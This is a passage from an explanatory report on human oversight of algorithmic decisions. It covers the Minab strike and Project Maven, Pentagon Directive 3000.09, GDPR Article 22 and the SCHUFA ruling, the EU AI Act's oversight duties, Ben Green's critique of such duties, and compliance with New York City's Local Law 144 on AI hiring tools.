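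The same kind of error happened long before Maven. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA gave the US military faulty data based partly on outdated maps, and an air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

A long approval process offers less protection than it seems to if everyone in it relies on the same record. Suppose five people review a target and each has a 40% chance of noticing that it is a school. If they check independently, the chance that all five miss it is

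$$0.6^5 \approx 0.08,$$

or 8%. If all five read only the same outdated record, none of them will notice, and adding five more reviewers will not help. Allegheny County's call screeners could correct a faulty score because they had heard the call and could open the family's true record. In Minab, the equivalent information was in new satellite images, on the school's website and in the analyst's note from 2019. Someone had to look outside the target file to find it.

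Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail if something seems odd. But reviewers who see only outdated information have little reason to request a comparison. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, told reporters that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to do the work. Bainbridge feared a similar loss of skill, although Shanahan did not attribute this one to automation.

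### One target every 86 seconds

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in 24 hours works out at one every 86 seconds on average:

$$\frac{86{,}400}{1{,}000} = 86.4.$$

This is the average interval between targets, not the time an officer spent on each one. Many people can review targets at once, and most of the work on fixed targets takes place before the first missile is launched. The Israeli military has said that it and the United States spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists. The average interval is therefore not comparable with the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer described for each name on Lavender's list, which was one person's time on one target.

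The review time depends on the number of reviewers $R$, the hours $H$ that each has available and the number of targets $N$:

$$t = \frac{R \times H}{N}.$$

If 50 analysts each spend ten hours on a list of 1,000 targets, each target gets an average of half an hour of one analyst's time. If the list doubles, that falls to 15 minutes, and if commanders also halve the time available, it falls to seven and a half. Nobody outside the military knows the real figures for the Iran campaign, or how unevenly staff divided their time between targets.

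The formula shows how an order from above can weaken review without changing the rules on who must approve a strike. A demand for more targets raises $N$, an earlier deadline reduces $H$, and dismissals reduce $R$. Faster software can make up for some of this, but only if it speeds up checking. According to the officials, Maven shortened the time needed to prepare lists. Commanders could have used the hours saved to verify the records, but the schedule required more than 1,000 targets on the first day.

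A basic check of 1,000 targets would have taken 17 analysts about one ten-hour day, if they had spent ten minutes on each target looking at a recent satellite image and searching the internet. Some civilian buildings would be harder to recognise than a school with a painted playground, but the military had weeks to prepare, and many DIA analysts work within Central Command. Time pressure helps to explain why staff missed the last chance to correct the record, but not why they missed the earlier ones.

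After the first day, the pace fell by more than half but still averaged about 400 targets a day. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, and Newsweek put the total after a month at 13,000. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Both statements can be true of the Minab strike, but a person's final decision protects civilians only if that person can find out what is in the building.

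### What is known about Claude

The US version of Maven runs partly on Claude, the large language model made by Anthropic. Published accounts of what it did in the Iran campaign vary:

| Source | What Claude reportedly does within Maven |
|---|---|
| The New York Times | Helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets |
| Albergotti | Quickly scans and summarises relevant documents |
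| Military Times | Ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes |
| The Decoder | Suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day |

The Decoder briefly summarises earlier reports and may attribute to Claude the output of Maven as a whole. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven suggested and prioritised targets and that pairing it with Claude sped up the campaign, but this does not establish which part of the software did what. None of these accounts shows that Claude processed the record of the Minab site. Anthropic declined to comment to the Post. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

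If Claude did draft legal justifications, the lawyers who reviewed them would have had the same problem as everyone else. A sound argument for attacking a naval facility can still lead to an attack on a school if the file lists the school as a naval facility. A fluent draft might also make a case look better examined than it was, but no published evidence shows this happened.

At the time, Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing Anthropic's ban on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The ban may not have covered the strike on Minab, because people approved the targets.

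### Checks added after the strike

After the strike, Palantir built new functions into Maven. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions re-examine the intelligence behind a target, check for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies "that human review may have missed". The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

AI can therefore also check people's work. This suits a case like Minab, because software can compare thousands of old records with new images without getting tired, and people evidently did not make that comparison. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing records with public services such as Google Maps and having a person examine any mismatch. Albergotti has likewise argued that AI could have prevented the strike.

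There is still little evidence that the new checks work. It comes from one unnamed person, who did not say how many anomalies the software found, how many were false alarms or whether any involved civilians. The checks could also encourage staff to expect the software to catch outdated records, an expectation some reportedly had too early. Suppose careful analysts find 40 of every 100 outdated records. If they stop looking, the military is still better off with software that finds 80, but software that finds only 30 lets more errors through than before.

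A warning doesn't help if commanders can set it aside to save time, as CNN reported they had already done with the warnings in the databases. A more specific alert, such as "a school now appears at this location", would be harder to ignore than a notice that a record is old. The Pentagon could also require a named officer to resolve the alert before the strike goes ahead.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error. He considers the greatest risk to be that nobody checks the results afterwards. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

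The US military's review after Minab was incomplete, according to Cohen's sources. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third stage, in which the DIA usually studies all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. Central Command also gave only a handful of officers access to interviews with those involved, although the material might have helped others avoid similar mistakes. A US official, however, said that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years.

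More than 120 House Democrats are also waiting for answers. In March, they asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. If so, they asked, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" Until the Pentagon publishes its report, outsiders cannot tell which officer approved the site, what that officer saw or how long the review took.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate these weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The weapons must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions.

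The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, though it is often mistaken for a ban on weapons that act without a person. Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-spotting experiment, made this point to Breaking Defense in 2023, when he was the Pentagon official in charge of the update.

The Pentagon's definitions also leave out most of what Maven does. The 2012 text, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Maven proposes targets and people approve them, so it is a decision-support system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon would have to update its definition before it could treat the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

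The directive may still have applied to part of the Minab strike. It covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a person has selected, and a guided missile could count as one. If so, the duty of appropriate care would fall on the officers who authorised the launch. The requirements for testing and design would apply to the missile, which seems to have gone where it was sent, but not to the software that put the school on a list of recommended targets.

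The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whatever software they use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed in this duty, that the failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

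On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is still the one to go by. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the directive's definitions sort weapons by their level of autonomy. If the new version keeps that approach, a system like Maven could remain outside the directive's main requirements no matter how much of the targeting work it does, as long as a person approves the result.

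Congress has begun to write parts of the policy into law. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers notifying lawmakers of waivers under the directive. A Senate panel has since approved a draft that would legally require human judgment, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the draft does not specify what that judgment would involve. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. To address the failures reported at Minab, a rule would have to specify how recent the intelligence must be, who has to check it and who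 may waive the check.

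## European laws that require a human reviewer

The Pentagon's directive requires human judgment without specifying what the person has to do. European law on jobs and credit has had a similar gap since 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. A 2023 court ruling narrowed the gap, and the EU's AI Act sets out more detailed duties that will apply from December 2027.

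### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a ruling on credit scores, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

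The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It covers a bank whose software refuses applicants by itself, but if an employee clicks "accept" on each refusal, the bank can argue that a person made the decision. Green points out that this gives organisations a reason to add superficial review.

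Having an employee approve the software's decision may even leave the applicant worse off, because the right to demand human intervention applies to decisions made by software alone. If software alone refused a woman a loan to replace her van, she could insist on explaining her lost income to someone. But if an employee had clicked "accept" on the refusal, the bank could answer that a person had already considered her case.

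In 2018, the EU's national data protection authorities jointly advised that human involvement must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". Britain's regulator later added that a decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if a human only rubber-stamps it.

### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving a negative report on her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked the agency to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. *To Score Is to Decide* (Nathan Genicot, Verfassungsblog, 2023) reports that SCHUFA told her her score was 85.96%. The agency described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made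 the decisions.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be an automated decision. The judges answered in December 2023 that it could. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Calculating a score is therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

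The judges wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because lenders generally do not have that information. The ruling did not ban credit scores, since the exceptions to Article 22 still apply. The judges left the German court to decide whether Germany's scoring law provides a valid exception, which that court had doubted.

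After this ruling, a loan officer's approval is no longer enough to show that a person made the decision. Suppose two banks buy the same score from a credit agency. Officers at the first bank refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while officers at the second interview these applicants and refuse 60. The score is very likely an automated decision at the first bank and probably not at the second. Genicot thinks the ruling will be hard to apply, because an agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it knows how a lender will use their scores. One solution he suggests is to treat every agency score as a decision.

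The judges set no threshold for "strongly". An obvious measure is how often officers follow the score, and some official guidance warns that a person who agrees with an algorithm too often may not really be deciding. But according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which could be because they trusted it blindly or because it was usually right.

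A bank that set a target for overrides to prove its officers' independence could make its decisions worse. Suppose its AI is right in 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the bank wants officers to override 5% of them. Even officers who spotted all 10 errors would have to overturn 40 correct recommendations to reach 50 overrides. The bank would then make 40 wrong decisions, compared with 10 by the AI alone.

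It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to a bank that builds its own model. The judges were worried about a gap that arises when an agency, a lender and a consumer are involved, but a bank with its own model has the information to explain a score. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the ruling more broadly. They argue that a decision can count as automated even if the person who made it had real power to decide otherwise, as long as the machine's output was decisive. They conclude that a company could meet all the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

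### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes software used to target job advertisements, filter applications, evaluate candidates, monitor staff, or make decisions on promotion and dismissal. It also includes software used to judge whether people are creditworthy or qualify for public benefits.

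Fraud detection is exempt, so the duties will cover the software that advises a loan officer but not the software that a fraud analyst at the same bank supervises. The entry on credit also refers only to natural persons, so it leaves out scores for companies, such as those the suppliers in Costello and colleagues' experiment used.

Under the Act, the developer of a listed system (the "provider") can exempt it by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. No authority checks this conclusion before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that software meant only to support a human decision can still sway people who over-rely on it, and that the duty to counter automation bias would not apply if it were exempted.

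*Employment*, a European Commission page of examples, partly answers this objection. A tool that ranks candidates stays high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a main input to their decisions. A background check also stays high-risk if its results may exclude candidates before anyone reads their files, even though human review is "formally part of the process". A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt. As in the SCHUFA ruling, the test is how much the output influences the result.

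Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army that uses AI to rank targets will therefore not have the oversight duties that the Act will place on an employer that uses AI to rank job applicants.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the systems in Annex III, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted that year, postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

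### What providers and deployers must do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which reviewers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 14(4)(b) adds that they must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

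The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must tell people when a listed system helps make decisions about them.

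The table sets these duties beside the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed.

| What a reviewer needs | Provider's duty (Article 14) | Deployer's duty (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | A way to override or stop the system | Authority |
| Knowledge to spot errors | Information on limits, help with interpreting output | Competence and training |
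| Self-control, including attention | Awareness of automation bias | "Necessary support" |
| The will to do the job properly | None | None stated |

Neither article mentions targets, bonuses or caseloads. But targets undermined review in Australia's Robodebt system, and a new evaluation policy changed how well loan officers in Zhejiang used what they learned. A regulator could treat a manageable caseload as part of the "necessary support", although Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

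The Act sets a precise staffing rule only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two trained people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border authorities. The Act has no such rule for jobs or credit. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide for small and medium-sized businesses, says that companies preparing for Article 26 tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission will publish guidelines on these duties separately from its guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

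### Enforcing a duty of awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only one, so the Act does not address algorithm aversion. They suggest that lawmakers may mind less when a person wrongly rejects a machine's advice than when a person wrongly follows it. This could encourage providers to design systems that make reviewers reject advice too often, which would harm deployers and the people whose cases they decide.

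The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. Research links the bias to the design of the screen, but also to reviewers' tiredness, workload and training, the difficulty of the task, and whether reviewers have to answer for the outcome. A provider can change the screen and the instructions, but only the bank using the system can cut a loan officer's caseload. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that Article 26, which does not mention automation bias, should oblige deployers to counter it too.

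A warning in the manual would probably not be enough to meet the provider's duty. Students in Skitka's flight simulator followed wrong instructions despite warnings, and professionals in the Commission's own experiment who had been warned followed a biased AI as often as a fair one. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice is not enough in law either, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

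Proving a breach would be difficult. An officer who wrongly refuses one applicant on the AI's advice may have had automation bias, or may have weighed the evidence and made an ordinary mistake. Telling the two apart requires many decisions, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-creating the working conditions in a later experiment would usually cost too much. There is no standard test for automation bias, so they think courts will have to rely on psychologists who examine the reviewers' instructions, the records and the time stamps. An expert who saw that an officer spent three seconds on each file would not need to know what the officer was thinking to identify automation bias.

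Some decisions also have no agreed right answer to compare with. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider that considers its hiring tool fair if it selects every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The tool picks four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is

$$\frac{0.30}{0.40} = 75\%$$

of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a reviewer could reasonably decide that nothing was wrong. The reviewer is also not bound by the provider's 80%, because EU discrimination law depends on context and has relied less on statistics.

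Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to the latest research on automation bias. They think testing each oversight arrangement for this bias might be the best check, but doubt that lawmakers will require such expensive tests for every high-risk system.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green thinks the trouble goes deeper than vague wording. The 41 documents he examined consisted of 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents on risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare. He found three kinds of requirement:

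| Requirement | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token reviewer is enough to avoid them |
| Human discretion | 14 | In Canada, a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People tend to override at the wrong times |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Explanations and training do not reliably stop people over-relying on AI |

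Green argues that people cannot do what any of these rules require. Police in London, for example, thought a live facial recognition system's matches were right about three times as often as they actually were. Explaining an algorithm's recommendation can even make people trust it more when it is wrong. Green does not expect better training to solve this, because judging whether an algorithm's prediction is good can be harder than making a prediction oneself.

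Green's claim is too sweeping for the evidence now available. Green himself mentions Allegheny County, where call screeners caught many of a faulty tool's errors. In later studies, endoscopists improved on their AI's diagnoses, and loan evaluators with rich information did better when they saw the algorithm's reasons. But these exceptions don't justify the rules he criticises. If review works in some workplaces and fails in others, lawmakers cannot assume that it will work wherever they require it.

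Green also claims that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable. His example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016, the court allowed judges to use it in sentencing if they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and has to be good enough to do so if it does. The contradiction may be less sharp than he suggests, since the score could matter in other cases even if it didn't in this one. He is more convincing when he says that the court should have examined the quality of COMPAS instead of relying on judges to make up for its faults.

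Even perfect review would not address all of Green's concerns. If a surveillance system violates people's rights when it works correctly, a reviewer who corrects its errors only makes it easier to defend.

### The reviewer as a "moral crumple zone"

An organisation that relies on human review can take credit for its algorithm's successes while blaming the reviewer for any failures. Austria's employment service, for instance, promoted its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, then told critics it was only a "second opinion".

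Green's clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said a detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. He had admitted the software was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

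The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

Operators can still be at fault. The EDPS describes a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show. Investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time and that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was watching the road. Bainbridge had warned 35 years earlier that people cannot keep up such a watch for long.

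The AI Act should reduce this problem in one respect, because it places oversight duties on providers and deployers, not on the reviewer. A bank that gave an officer two minutes per file would have to defend that choice. But providers and deployers may still blame each other. Laux and Ruschemeier think it will be hard to say which is responsible when a reviewer relies too heavily on a system that one designed and the other deployed.

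### Approval before use

Green would have public agencies prove their case before they use an algorithm. An agency would start by writing a report on whether the algorithm suits the decision at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, he would ban outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how far the decision calls for individual judgment and whether rigorous tests show that the algorithm is reliable:

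| | Unreliable algorithm | Reliable algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Little need for judgment | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | The algorithm makes most or all decisions |
| Great need for judgment | People decide alone | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then with the staff who would use the system. The agency would have to keep monitoring the staff's decisions afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial bias.

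Under Green's proposal, a government agency would publish its report on an algorithm and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approved it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting. National agencies could invite public comments and respond to them, as American agencies already do when they write regulations.

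Under this approach, the argument about blame after a wrongful arrest would cover why the police department bought the system and on what evidence, as well as what the detective did. Green would also put the burden of proof on agencies, presuming that human oversight does not work until they show that it does.

Green's proposal also has weaknesses. Leaving people in charge until research supports the algorithm can do harm if they decide badly, as most bail judges in one American city seem to have done. Experiments with the public can mislead, since West Point cadets were much better than civilians at resisting wrong advice about aircraft. Green also wrote the proposal for governments, where a city council can vote on a police department's software, and no elected body approves the model a bank uses to score loans.

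### Testing reviewers and hearing applicants

The European Data Protection Supervisor accepts much of Green's criticism but treats oversight as something organisations can design, test and improve. It recommends giving reviewers enough time for each case, training that includes real system failures, outside audits and, for critical decisions, a second reviewer who does not know the first reviewer's decision. It also describes how airports keep baggage screeners alert by randomly inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans and immediately telling screeners whether they caught them.

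A bank could adapt this method to loans by showing an officer the files of 50 past loans that customers repaid, each with a false recommendation to refuse. If the officer approves 20, this suggests they correct about 40% of wrongful refusals, though with only 50 files the true rate could easily be anywhere from 28% to 54%. Repeating the test with loans that ended in default would show how often the officer overturns correct refusals. If colleagues who see the same files without a recommendation approve 40 of the 50 good loans, the gap between 20 and 40 measures how far the AI's advice misleads people. This is the kind of evidence that Laux and Ruschemeier say courts will lack. But the officer cannot phone a past applicant, so the test would miss any soft information that an interview brings out.

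A person who loses a job or a loan also has an interest in giving their side to someone who can change the result. Accuracy tests don't measure whether review serves that interest, but the GDPR protects it by allowing people to express their point of view and contest an automated decision. Green agrees that governments should respond to individual circumstances, though he objects that a right to ask for review puts the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed.

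Review on request may nevertheless correct errors more efficiently than review of every case. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommended refusals, 100 of them wrong, an officer who corrects 40% of the errors and overturns 5% of the correct refusals approves 40 good customers and 45 who default. If the officer reviews only applicants who object, and half of the 100 good customers object but only a tenth of the other 900 do, then at the same rates the officer approves 20 of the 50 good customers and four or five of the 90 others. About 82% of the overrides are right, compared with 47% when the officer reviews everyone. The officer may do better still, because applicants who object can supply facts that the AI never had.

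However, 80 of the 100 good customers still get no loan, compared with 60 under full review. The advantage also disappears if good customers are no more likely to object than anyone else. Green warns that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and a bank that waits for complaints will never correct its mistakes about them.

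## United States hiring: what employers did when oversight was left to them

From December 2027, the AI Act will require European employers to give competent people authority over the software that ranks job applicants. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers such software but doesn't require anyone to review the results. Employers must test the software and tell the public about it only if it counts heavily enough in their decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether it does. Unlike the hiring experiments, which tested how well reviewers do their job, New York's experience is evidence of how employers behave when nobody checks what they say about their reviewers.

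### Which tools the law covers

Local Law 144 applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, classify, rank or recommend people for a job or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. According to its guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers every stage of screening as well as the final choice, if the job is linked to an office in the city. It doesn't cover software that searches a bank of CVs for people to approach, because those people haven't applied for a specific job.

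An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, as in the 80% test that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. In an example from the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), 51.7% of white applicants and 43.6% of Black applicants move forward, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. American regulators use the same 80% threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, as a rough test for possible discrimination, but Local Law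 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool produces a low ratio has to publish the result but can keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. It also doesn't have to report how often recruiters overrode the tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) adds that the city's guidance seems to let auditors merge data from different jobs and employers, which can hide bias. Suppose a tool selects 60% of men and 40% of women for engineering jobs, and 40% of men and 60% of women for nursing jobs. If 100 men and 100 women apply for each kind of job, the tool selects 100 men and 100 women in total, and the merged impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity.

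### How human judgment takes a tool outside the law

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The department's final rule limits this phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The same software can therefore fall inside or outside the law:

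| How an employer uses an AI score | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below a cut-off and considers nothing else | Yes |
| Gives the score 40% of the weight, and the CV and interview 30% each | Yes |
| Gives the score, CV and interview equal weight | No |
| Lets the score overrule a recruiter's conclusion | Yes |

*10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, notes that the definition "appears to permit" employers to skip the audit in any other situation. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found industry lobbying helped shape the definition.

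Official weights can also understate a tool's influence. Suppose an AI, a recruiter and an interviewer each mark applicants out of 10, and the employer adds the marks together. The AI officially counts for only a third of the decision, so the law doesn't apply. One applicant gets 9 from the AI and 6 from each person, a total of 21. Another gets 3 from the AI and 7 from each person, a total of 17. The first applicant wins although both people preferred the second, because the AI's marks vary more than theirs.

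An employer doesn't have the same excuse when its recruiter approves every recommendation without reading the files, because the tool then decides everything. But the employer itself judges whether this is happening, and can describe the recruiter's role as independent judgment. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that if a manager in practice pays most attention to the AI, it isn't clear how anyone would find out. Article 22 of the GDPR left a similar gap, although Europe's highest court has since ruled that a score's actual influence matters.

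### A search of 391 employers' websites

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the required information a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Many of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs. The researchers checked what the students found, and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

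| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. Employers that posted nothing may have used no AI, or used it in a way that the definition excludes. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, may not have heard of the law, or may have paid for an audit and hidden the result. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

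No audit could be found for 253 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city. Anywhere from none to all of those 253 could be breaking the law, depending on how many use a covered tool. The 14 employers that posted audits would represent 70% compliance if only 20 of the 267 used such a tool, but 7% if 200 did. An inspector would need to know how each employer uses its software to determine the actual rate.

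Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Their replies don't show how many based that claim on the role of human judgment in their decisions, but public statements suggest that some did. Several employers told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the law still covers a tool that is given the most weight. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, so the law did change some behaviour.

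Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but employers have a reason to withhold bad results. The fine for posting nothing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while a bad audit could become evidence in an expensive discrimination case. In a companion study, some auditors said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Wright and colleagues also noticed that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8.

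A longer search found more audits but did not remove the uncertainty. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, published by employers, software vendors and auditors. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants, though it doesn't always include AI. The researchers also found many tools could fail the four-fifths rule if auditors counted the applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data.

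### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and called the city's 311 helpline to see what happened to complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

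The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. In its guide, it tells people to give the name and type of the tool and describe any notice they received. Someone whose employer did not disclose its use of AI is unlikely to know these details, so the department may hear least often about the worst violations.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations, including problems with the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors. The department had hardly used the city's own technology experts. All 32 companies had already published audits, so the comparison covered only employers that accepted the law applied to them. It did not cover those that had decided they were exempt.

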